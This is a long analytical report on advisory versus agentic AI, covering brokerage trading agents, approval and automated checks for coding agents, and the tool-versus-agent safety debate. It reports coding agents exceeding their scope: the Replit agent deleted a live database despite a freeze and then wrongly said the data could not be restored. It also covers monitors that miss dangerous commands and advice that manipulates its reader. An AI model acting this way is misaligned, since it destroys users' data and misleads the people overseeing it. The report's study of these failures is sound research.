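Robinhood, an American broker popular with small investors, opened its platform to customers' own agents on 27 May 2026. Robinhood's launch announcement (2026) describes a separate account for the agent's trades, a notification after each trade, and a button that disconnects the agent. The customer chooses how much to put in the account. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), Public had begun offering agents in March, and Coinbase and SoFi followed Robinhood in June.

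The separate account caps what the agent can spend, but it limits losses less reliably once the agent can trade options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price. Robinhood warns that losses on some complex options strategies can exceed the original investment, and that agents may be hard to stop in real time.

Robinhood's later product page, *Put institutional power to work*, describes approval of each trade as the default, so trading becomes agentic only if the customer switches approvals off. The page also advertises a coming feature that will let agents research and trade continuously. Customers who want overnight trades will have to be awake to approve them or switch approvals off.

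Robinhood says it does "not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, and that customers bear all the risk of their orders. In June 2026 two Democratic members of the US House led a letter asking the SEC 13 questions about such products (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes a broker's duties on best interest, supervision and best execution, and when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also worried that agents trained on similar data might all buy or sell at once and amplify market swings.

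The market access rule covers customers who direct their own trades through a broker's connection, so it seems fairly clear that a broker with that access must block erroneous orders whether a person or a model came up with them. It is much less clear who, if anyone, owes the teacher a duty to consider her roof. If her agent picks the bicycle maker, the broker can say that it recommended nothing, and the agent's developer may not be a registered adviser.

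SEC Chairman Paul Atkins does not think AI needs an entirely new set of rules, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets*. But he has said the SEC may write rules on how broker definitions apply to software-based trading interfaces, which could settle some of these questions.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, has focused on the firms' own agents. Its report for 2026 was the first to cover them. In it, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA warns that agents may act without human validation and beyond what the user intended. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Greg Ruppert lists "trade execution agents" among the types that firms are exploring, and says that FINRA's existing rules still apply.

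In December 2026 FINRA went further, suggesting that firms give agents no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts, keep detailed logs, and make clear who can shut an agent down (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). These suggestions are not rules, and some brokers now sell customers the access that FINRA recommends withholding from agents. Almazora also reports that a quarter of FINRA's member firms now say they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

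The wealth manager Arca says it already works in this way. *The agent can prepare the decision without owning it (Arca)* (Neely, 2026) summarises "Agents Prompt People", an interview that Arca's Aman Singh gave to the technology podcast Latent Space. Singh says Arca's agents work on a client's affairs for up to ten days. They map where the client's money is, prepare a plan (to pay a tax bill, for example) and track who is responsible for each step. Fixed code prevents them from moving money, selling assets or writing to the client. A person reviews the finished plan, changes it if necessary and carries it out. No outside test supports the company's description of its system.

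If the description is accurate, Arca's agents cannot commit a client's money, however badly they err. Neely points out that they still select the evidence and rank the options before an adviser sees them. Suppose an agent overlooks a savings account and proposes selling $30,000 of shares to pay the tax. The adviser can reject the sale but may have no reason to look for the savings account, so preventing the mistake depends on how well the adviser checks.

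### What other fields could borrow

A benefits agency could easily copy the rule that a trading system must switch off after too many repeated executions. If its software normally finds 40 cases of fraud a day, the agency could make it stop at 200 and require a named official to check a sample before restarting it. The agency could also adopt the requirement to record who approved each change to the software, and the European rule that a firm remains fully responsible for trading software it buys.

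These controls work best against behaviour that nobody wanted. Knight's managers would have welcomed anything that stopped Power Peg. But the department that ran Robodebt intended to send large numbers of debt notices, and a limit on volume cannot show that a formula is unlawful, so the official in charge of restarting the system would probably have restarted it.

Making a named person responsible has a similar weakness. Knight's chief executive signed his certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure, relying on reviews that had not examined the relevant risk. Having to sign gives someone a reason to look for problems, but Knight would have gained more from having a second technician compare the eight servers.

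Testing is harder to transfer to language models. A firm can run a conventional trading algorithm repeatedly on the same market data and expect the same orders, but an agent may respond differently to the same request or encounter text that no tester anticipated. For agents, the European practice of starting a new algorithm with tight limits on what it may trade and closer monitoring is probably more useful than a longer test beforehand.

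In trading, the exchanges provide a second safeguard that few other fields have. Rules in the handbook of the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, say they must limit how many orders each member can send per second and be able to suspend a member or cancel its orders. There is no such intermediary between the agency's software and a claimant's bank account.

Market rules also rely on each order having a price and a quantity, which software can compare with a limit in a fraction of a second. A refusal of housing benefit has no comparable number that would reveal a mistake. The rules give the person on the other side of a trade no right to reasons or an appeal, because that person chose to trade. Even within finance, they do little to prevent unwise trades. An agent could pass every pre-trade check while putting the teacher's $10,000 into a failing company, if it bought in ordinary amounts at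 the market price.

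## Software development: from suggested code to executed commands

Software developers were the first to use AI agents on a large scale. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's Claude models, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls from customers' own software. The same coding product can be advisory, agentic or both, depending on its settings and on what the team does with the finished code.

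### From a pricing bug to a live website

A theatre charges $10 for children aged 12 or under and $20 for everyone else. A father complains that the website charged him $20 for his 12-year-old. The cause is a line of code that gives the child price to anyone "under 12" instead of "12 or under".

With *autocomplete*, the developer starts retyping the line, the tool shows the rest in grey, and she presses Tab to accept it. This changes only a file on her laptop, and she can undo it with one keystroke. The suggestion is advisory because she can read and judge such a short line at a glance.

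She could instead hand the complaint to an agent that works on its own copy of the code. The agent corrects the line, adds an automatic test for a 12-year-old, and opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge its changes into the team's shared code. A colleague reviews a *diff*, which shows the removed and added lines, and decides whether to merge the changes. The agent has used computing power and sent a notification without asking, but the fix is still advisory. Some products enforce this arrangement. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the coding agent of GitHub, a code-hosting service, can save work to its own branch but cannot push it directly to the team's default branch.

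In a third arrangement, the agent works on the developer's laptop and asks her before it runs each command. It has to run commands to test the fix, but a command can do almost anything the developer can, such as deleting files, installing software or changing a database. Some of this is hard to undo. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the "rewind" feature reverses the agent's direct edits to files but not changes made by its shell commands.

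The agent could also run the same commands without asking. Suppose the tests need an empty database, and the agent empties the first one it finds. The developer loses a few minutes if that database holds test data, but if it holds the theatre's bookings, she needs a backup to recover them.

Finally, the team may release every change automatically once it passes the tests. If the agent mistakenly writes "12 or over" in both the code and its test, the website starts selling $10 tickets to adults. The developer can restore the old code in five minutes, but if 300 adults have already bought tickets, the theatre has lost $3,000 and is unlikely to ask them for the difference. Children under 12 have paid $20. The system is now authoritative as well as agentic, because it determines what a family entitled to the child price has to pay.

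| Stage | What takes effect | Who approves it | What the team can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | One line in a local file | The developer | Everything |
| Pull request | A proposal, then the fix if someone merges it | A colleague, for the fix | The merge |
| Commands with approval | Whatever each command does | The developer, one command at a time | Most file edits, but not every deletion or message |
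| Commands without approval | The same | Nobody | The same |
| Automatic release | A new version for every customer | Nobody | The code, but not purchases made in the meantime |

A team can require human approval for commands, releases, both or neither. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that agents at Adobe and at the self-driving company Nuro run commands without asking, but hand finished pull requests to engineers for review. These agents are agentic when they run commands, but their proposed code changes are advisory because engineers review them. A team that instead approved every command but released code automatically would protect its developers' laptops but leave its customers less protected.

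Reviewing a pull request can also become a formality. The theatre's one-line fix is easy to check, but agents often change many files at once. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which pull requests co-written by an AI received fewer comments and reviews, and went through faster, than those written only by humans.

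### Less approval, more interruption

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use drew on interactive Claude Code sessions and 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software.

At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

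Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, but now by watching it work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, and it would move them from "in the loop" to "on the loop". But the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures show that people were watching, but not whether they would have stopped a dangerous command in time.

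The comparison also involves different kinds of user. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start, or given it harder tasks that needed more correction.

Anthropic had Claude classify tool calls made through its API. Claude found some sign of a human in the loop in 73% of calls and judged 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest ones (87%).

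The 73% is an upper bound on the human involvement visible in the calls. Anthropic's staff checked Claude's classifications and found that it was nearly always correct when it detected no human, but sometimes detected one where there was none. "Some sign of a human" also covers much more than a person approving the action. The true figure might be higher if customers' staff reviewed the results later, which Anthropic could not see.

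The 0.8% figure is also easy to misread, because it is a share of individual calls and one job may involve hundreds. If a typical job took 100 calls, the average would be almost one irreversible action per job, although a few types of agent probably account for most of them. It can also be hard to tell from a single call whether a deletion is permanent, because someone may have a backup. The sample came from one company, gave extra weight to agents that make many small calls, and included some tests and simulations that Anthropic could not separate from real work.

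Anthropic concluded that regulators should not require a person to approve every action an agent takes, because this would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. Six months later, Anthropic stopped asking for that approval by default.

### The switch to automatic approval

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans in "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks commands and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. When a command is blocked, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again. In October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Users can still choose to approve everything themselves, but by default a command can now run without anyone's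 approval, so the system is agentic even when the second model works as intended.

Anthropic justified the change partly by noting that users approved 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar action, but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. The high approval rate proves little by itself, since most commands are harmless. The frequent rejections suggest that users read the plans, although they may reject a plan only because they prefer a different design.

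Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89%).

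Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers stopped 6 that it allowed. The other cells of the table can be calculated from these numbers.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers to the automated check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. For reviewers who behave like this, requiring a click as well as the check would take a great deal of time and stop almost no additional commands.

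Developers at work may behave differently from the testers, who had no code of their own to lose. Someone who knows that a computer is disposable has less reason to worry about a command that would wipe it, so the 13.6% could be too low for a developer connected to her company's live systems. On the other hand, people who know they are in a study may pay more attention than usual. Anthropic also chose clearly dangerous commands, and real mistakes are often harder for people and software to recognise.

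The automated check did less well on harder cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account by its engineers, describes a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee had asked for. The check missed 17% of them, or about nine. It usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (pull request) as consent to overwrite the code's shared history. The post calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, and reports that the check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

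Data from real sessions also favour auto mode, but less clearly than the experiment does. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the systems flagged three times as large a share of auto mode sessions, the overall rate of harm would be higher in auto mode.

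Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, and it reports that business-plan users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. It also designed the check and commissioned the experiment. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for small changes in the design to reverse, but a replication by another company on developers' own projects would be more convincing. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He would prefer to run agents without access to anything they could damage badly.

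Before auto mode, a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off, so for many users it replaced having no checks rather than manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Whether people would do better with better requests

The experiment compared the automated check with the way Claude Code used to ask for approval. It did not test a system that asks less often and explains more.

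Fewer requests would probably help somewhat. The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. But even the early figure is low, so fatigue within the session cannot be the main reason they failed to stop so many.

What the approval request shows may matter more. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that plans and diffs give reviewers the most information, while most requests in real products show only a one-line command. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems, though these developers may simply be more careful in general.

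In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested approval requests written in plain language. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. A second group saw only ten requests, because an automated check let the rest through, and blocked 53.9%, so fewer requests did not make them more vigilant. A third group wrote its own rules in advance, mostly choosing "ask me", but then approved more of the excessive actions than either of the other groups.

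The 59.6% looks far better than the testers' 13.6%, but Yan's participants faced different risks, and more than a third of the requests they saw were excessive. A developer may see one excessive request in a thousand, which makes it much harder to stay alert.

Developers also want agents to ask at better moments. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% when instructions were ambiguous. At the theatre, the agent could run its tests without asking, then stop before touching the bookings and show how many records it was about to change. "Delete 48,000 bookings" is much easier to judge than the command that would do it. The software would still have to recognise which commands need approval, and any it missed would run without anyone checking them. Approving the plan beforehand would not catch those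 commands, because a plan to "run the tests" does not mention emptying a database.

### Damage during ordinary work

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit. He described what he wanted in plain language and left the programming to the agent. After nine days the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, and according to Fortune (2025), the agent wrote that it had violated an instruction not to proceed without human approval.

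The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he tried anyway and succeeded. Press reports repeated the agent's statement that it had "panicked", but a model's account of its own behaviour is just more generated text, and this agent had also been wrong about whether the data could be restored.

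The warnings were instructions, and the agent could still delete the data because it had direct access to the live database. Lemkin's team had not realised that the test version of the app also used that database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would give the test and live versions separate databases. Replit's current documentation states that the agent cannot modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. When a user publishes a new version, Replit flags database changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves. Masad also promised a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything, which would make it purely advisory.

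In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 500 test scenarios to find out how often agents overreach on harmless requests. In one, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, but another, which looks old, holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the two rubbish files and ask about the rest. Three of the four products in the example destroyed the passwords.

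Each scenario had forbidden actions that software could detect, and the agent could always complete the task without them. Qu and colleagues ran about 7,500 trials with four products and six underlying models. Three of the models ran in all four products:

| Product | Share of runs with an out-of-scope action, by model |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11.8% to 27.7% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% to 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.0% to 13.1% |
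| OpenHands | 0.2% to 4.5% |

The product made more difference than the model. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to OpenHands stopping to ask before it continues. OpenHands completed about as many tasks as the other products, though its figures leave out runs that took too long. The researchers had switched off requests for approval, so the rates show how many mistakes a reviewer or automated check would have to catch.

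Telling the agent what it was allowed to do also reduced overstepping. In 76 paired scenarios, Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never overstepped when the request stated the permitted scope, but did so in 17.1% of runs when Qu and colleagues deleted that passage. Across the broader set of scenarios, where other details also varied, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points.

These rates probably overstate how often agents overreach in everyday work, because the researchers included only scenarios that would tempt a careless agent. When a person rechecked 50 runs, they judged about a quarter of those the software had flagged to be acceptable, all in one type of scenario. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up with 10,000 runs, found overreach in 19.5%, close to AuthorizationBench's 19.2%, but it also used scenarios designed to provoke overreach.

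Coding agents have caused real losses on ordinary tasks, sometimes very quickly. Qu and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which a coding agent erased the live database and backup of a company called PocketOS. By the customer's account, the deletion took nine seconds, which leaves almost no time for the interruptions that experienced users rely on.

### When a click decides nothing

An agent that waits for a person to approve each command is advisory only if that person can judge the command and does so before approving it.

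A developer asked to approve a command often can't tell from the request what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but it runs whatever is in setup.py, which the request does not show. Human review played a part in 105 of the reports. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without its effects. Some reports fall into both groups.

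Other users could judge a command but don't read the request carefully. Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 software practitioners about approval requests. Only 47.7% said they read them carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed and 20.6% approved by default. People tend to overstate their diligence, so the share who read carefully may be even lower.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its commands without a close look. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to do this than those who had not (70% compared with 43%). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long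 people had used agents, so it does not seem to be explained only by heavy users both hearing of more problems and approving more actions.

The theatre's developer might read every line of the fix but approve 60 commands without reading any. Only the fix would then be advisory. The agent would not strictly be agentic, because it still waits for her approval. But since she approves everything, the theatre should set the agent's access as if it ran commands without asking, and give it a login that cannot change the bookings.

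## Whether AI systems can be kept advisory

The theatre can protect its bookings by giving its coding agent a weaker login. Since long before coding agents existed, people have disagreed about whether they could limit much more capable AI to giving advice, and whether they would still want to use it if they did.

### Software that shows its answer and stops

Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticised the institute, a charity that hoped to make superintelligent AI safe by giving it the right goals. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% even if 100 of the best-qualified people had checked those goals. He thought "tool" AI would be much safer.

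Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. An agent would do the same calculation but carry out the result. If a florist used a tool that showed the three quickest routes for its delivery van, a dispatcher who knew that the wedding venue locks its back gate could pick the second. An agent would send the van on the quickest route without offering that choice. He argued that programmers can separate calculating from executing in nearly all modern software, so they can leave out the instruction to execute. He saw no reason to expect deception from a program that only reports its calculation.

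Some critics replied that scoring options well requires data, and that collecting data is already a kind of action. Karnofsky's tool would work with the data it had and tell people what else to collect. The florist's software, for example, would recommend a test drive on Saturday morning without sending anyone. Karnofsky added that people could gradually let a tool collect data without review once this had proved safe. That is sensible, but an advisory system becomes agentic through a series of such permissions.

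Others told Karnofsky that somebody would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that such people would also ignore theories of safe goals, so security measures would be needed to stop them. This answer supports his criticism of the charity, but it doesn't show that a world with safe tools would avoid dangerous agents.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible AI systems into four types in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's notes on the book, an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next, and a sovereign acts on its own to pursue aims that may be long-range. A participant in the group's next discussion, *Superintelligence 16*, quotes Bostrom's definition of the fourth type, a tool, as a system "not designed to exhibit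 goal-directed behaviour".

| Type | At the florist | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Tells the dispatcher which route is quickest at 4 p.m. | Advisory, if the dispatcher can judge and reject the answer |
| Genie | Books and pays a courier for one order, then waits | Agentic |
| Sovereign | Runs all deliveries, month after month | Agentic |
| Tool | Scores routes without pursuing a goal of its own | Depends on what the florist connects it to |

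Like most scales of automation, Bostrom's types do not include a separate category for authoritative AI. If a benefits agency treated an oracle's answers as final, the system would still be classed as an oracle because it would only be answering questions. Bostrom was writing about how to control a very powerful system, so his types describe how an AI relates to its operators.

A genie could also describe what it is about to do and wait for approval. The preview helps only if it mentions whatever the operator would object to. *Superintelligence 15* points out that a genie with a mistaken idea of what people value may not know which details to mention. The florist might approve a cheap courier without learning that the flowers will spend three hours in a hot van.

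According to the notes, Bostrom also thinks that genies and sovereigns differ only slightly, that each type of system could more or less imitate the others, and that how the types rank by safety is less obvious than it seems. An oracle that works perfectly gives great power to whoever asks it questions.

### Why tools might become agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen replied to Karnofsky in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen argues that people who build and use AI are pushed toward agents because agents get more done and may also be more intelligent.

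The economic pressure comes from the time people take to approve things. Suppose the florist's software plans a route in 10 seconds and the dispatcher takes 50 seconds to approve it. Software that plans in 1 second would cut the total only from 60 seconds to 51. Removing the dispatcher would then cut it to 1 second. This follows from Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one step can't save more time than that step takes. In high-frequency trading, Branwen notes, if a human overseer accounts for half the delay, no improvement in the software can make the whole process more than twice as fast.

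Human involvement may also eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Branwen, players increasingly won by exploiting errors made by the human on the other side, including clicks on the wrong square.

Amdahl's law can also be a reason to keep the person. The florist makes 20 deliveries a day, so approvals take less than 17 minutes in total, while the driving takes hours. Branwen mentions an AI that suggests drug molecules for doctors to test. A clinical trial takes years, so an extra day of human review before it starts would hardly matter. The pressure to remove people is strongest when decisions are numerous, small and urgent.

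The argument about intelligence is that a program that chooses its own tests can learn from far fewer examples. Suppose the florist wants to know, to the nearest hour, how long roses can stay out of water and still recover, and the answer lies between 0 and 128 hours. If all roses behave alike, a program that learns from roses left out for random times needs results from about 128 roses. A program that chooses each test can halve the remaining range every time, so it needs only 7. In simple problems like this, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε random examples, but only about log(1/ε) well-chosen ones.

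Branwen extends this idea to almost every part of machine learning, arguing that systems do better when they can choose which part of an image to examine, how long to calculate, which examples to learn from and even how to design their successors. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, but became superhuman by playing against itself. Branwen adds that an agent can always match a tool by choosing not to act, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

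However, most of these choices happen inside a computer. They use computing power, which a developer can cap, and none of them requires access to money or email. AlphaGo learned by acting, yet the finished program could display its chosen move to a human player. Branwen's second argument therefore gives developers a strong reason to let systems act during training, but a weaker one to let them act for customers afterwards. The remaining danger is that a system trained to get results will keep pursuing them when its users only want an answer.

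Recent experience mostly bears on the economic argument. Experienced users of coding agents chose automatic approval more often than beginners, even before it became the default. The same model runs with or without approval, so these users gained time rather than a more intelligent system. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that companies make AI agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. It also asserts that training AI to be more effective makes it behave more like an agent. That would support Branwen's second argument, but the popularity of agents is not evidence for that argument.

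### Advice that steers its reader

Withholding permissions doesn't prevent harm if the advice itself manipulates the person who acts on it. *Superintelligence 16* distinguishes between searching for a good plan and searching for a message that gets results. The florist's software could look for the plan that would deliver the most flowers if someone followed it, or for the message to the dispatcher that would lead to the most deliveries. Searching for a message favours persuasive ones, so it might produce one that doesn't mention that the driver would have to speed. Searching for a plan might produce the same reckless plan, but nothing in that search would favour hiding the problem.

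Dispatchers can still miss a problem that nobody has hidden. Branwen cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's point that a tool's summary may omit an important drawback or present a plan in its most attractive light. Common training methods also mix the two searches, because rewarding a model for answers that people rate highly partly trains it to produce messages that influence people.

Even honest advice may lead people to turn an advisory system into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan that uses the resources of the person in charge, which include the AI itself. If the florist asks how to double sales with the present staff, the best answer may well be to connect the software to the ordering system and let it act on its own.

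### Many narrow services, or separate planners and executors

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, instead of a single all-purpose AI. Together, as Drexler describes them, these services could do what a general AI could do, including developing new services. The florist might use one to forecast demand, another to plan routes and a third to book couriers within a fixed budget. None of them would need a goal that outlasted its task. Branwen lists Drexler's report as the opposing view, that narrow tools will win out economically despite the benefits of agency.

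A bounded service can still be agentic, as the courier service is whenever it spends money without approval. Its limits reduce the damage it can do, as a cap on order size does for trading software, but they work less well once someone links the services. If the demand forecast automatically triggers orders for flowers, and those orders trigger courier bookings, software is running most of the business even though each service has a narrow job. Drexler does not claim to have solved the problem, and in a passage that *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes, he writes that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

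Another option is to use separate systems for planning and action. The planner would have access to the florist's orders and traffic data but could not change anything. The executor could book couriers but would only follow the plan it received. A person would set the goal and decide whether to pass the plan to the executor. The florist could then compare plans from two competing planners and keep the executor's permissions very narrow.

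If a script passes the plan to the executor, the two systems together are as agentic as one system would be. If the dispatcher passes it on, the arrangement works only as well as the dispatcher can judge the plan. A vague step such as "sort out the address problem" would also leave the executor to do its own planning.

*LLMs as a planning overhang* raises a different objection, that advice-only planners would make later agents more dangerous by giving them good plans from the start. It considers the opposite policy of speeding up work on agents and slowing work on planners, so that agents are developed while the available plans are still poor. That policy makes sense only if nobody can prevent agents from being built. Developers have since built many, often by adding tools to models that people had been using for advice.

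### A predictor without goals

The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio wants to build AI that has no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that imitating people and maximising rewards may both give AI systems goals that nobody intended, such as self-preservation. Their alternative, "Scientist AI", would develop theories to explain its data and use them to give probabilistic answers to questions. They hope people will use it to speed up science, check the actions of AI agents and help build more powerful AI safely.

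A system with no goals can still affect what it predicts. If it forecasts that a candidate will lose an election, some of the candidate's supporters may stay home. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI does not exist or has no influence.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the proposal into a formal argument. Ordinary language models learn to continue sentences such as "the bridge is safe". The new system's Predictor would instead learn from records of who claimed what, for example that a contractor said in March that the bridge was safe. It would treat the bridge's actual safety as a separate statement and estimate the probability that it is true. A story in which a robot pleads for its life would then be evidence about what people write, rather than behaviour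 to copy. Training would also never reward the Predictor for what happened after someone used its predictions.

Any action would come from ordinary code around the Predictor, which people could inspect. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper that combines Scientist AI with other controls, gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose the Predictor puts the chance of a serious outage at 1% without the patch and 3% with it. The guardrail compares the two using log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of harm:

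**ln(0.03/0.97) − ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 1.12**

If the developer has set the limit at 1, the guardrail blocks the patch. If the Predictor had estimated the risk with the patch at 2%, the difference would be about 0.70 and the guardrail would allow the installation.

This makes the whole system agentic, because it changes software without a person approving the change. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor non-agentic because it does not choose its answers to bring about an outcome, but whether a system is advisory depends on how its answers are used. The 2026 paper states that its guarantees do not stop anyone from using the Predictor inside an agentic system.

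The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. The main intuition is that a catastrophe would require many wrong answers that fit together. In a simplified example, a harmful plan has to pass 20 checks, and a faulty Predictor has a 10% chance of missing the danger in each. If the errors are independent, the plan has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of passing them all. But if the training data contain nothing about a new kind of hazard, the Predictor could miss it all 20 times for the same reason. The proof also measures danger by what the data support, which may differ from the truth, and it does not cover uncoordinated honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

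The 2026 paper sets requirements for turning ordinary text into records of who claimed what, but gives no finished algorithm for doing so. Progress since 2025 has therefore been mainly theoretical, and neither paper tests a working Scientist AI.

A user could turn a finished advisory system into an agent without altering it. The user would ask what to do next to reach some goal, follow the advice, report what happened and ask again. A short program could take over the user's part. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025 and called for security measures and laws to prevent it. Such measures would be harder to enforce if anyone could download the model than if the developer kept it on its own servers and could monitor for this pattern of questions.

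### What advice-only use costs

Many people in business are more worried about giving AI too little power than too much. On 2 January 2026, Jamin Ball's newsletter *Clouded Judgement*, which covers cloud software companies, published "Authority Is the AI Bottleneck". In an online discussion of the article, a commenter named scresswell agreed with its central point that AI systems bring step changes when they are allowed to act, but only marginal gains in efficiency when they advise. "Authority" here means permission to act, so it covers agentic systems as well as authoritative ones.

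Paul Cheek, a senior lecturer at the MIT Sloan School of Management, makes a similar case in his book *No One Works Here*. He recommends taking people out of the loop when machines can make better and faster decisions. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled give him some support where the AI performs better than the person, but a company has to know that it does.

The commenter objected that the article seemed to recommend authority everywhere. A company can't take back leaked data, and it may never recover deleted records or its customers' trust. The comment describes a British case in which a system error that began in 2021 led to wrongful speeding fines for thousands of drivers. The authorities can refund a fine, but a refund does not restore a job that a driver lost along with a licence. The commenter concedes that the error was human, but the harm would have been just as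 hard to undo if an AI had caused it. On this view, AI should have authority in prototypes and many internal systems, but it should only advise, as a deliberate safeguard, where mistakes are public, dangerous or permanent.

A rough calculation shows when the safeguard is worth its cost. Suppose each approval costs $1 of staff time, one action in 10,000 would cause serious harm, and the reviewer catches 20% of those. Preventing one serious harm then takes 50,000 approvals on average and costs the company $50,000. That is far too much for the florist, where the worst mistake is probably a ruined wedding order, but cheap for a hospital whose software changes drug doses. A reviewer who caught 80% would reduce the cost to $12,500, so improving the review can matter as much as deciding whether to have one.

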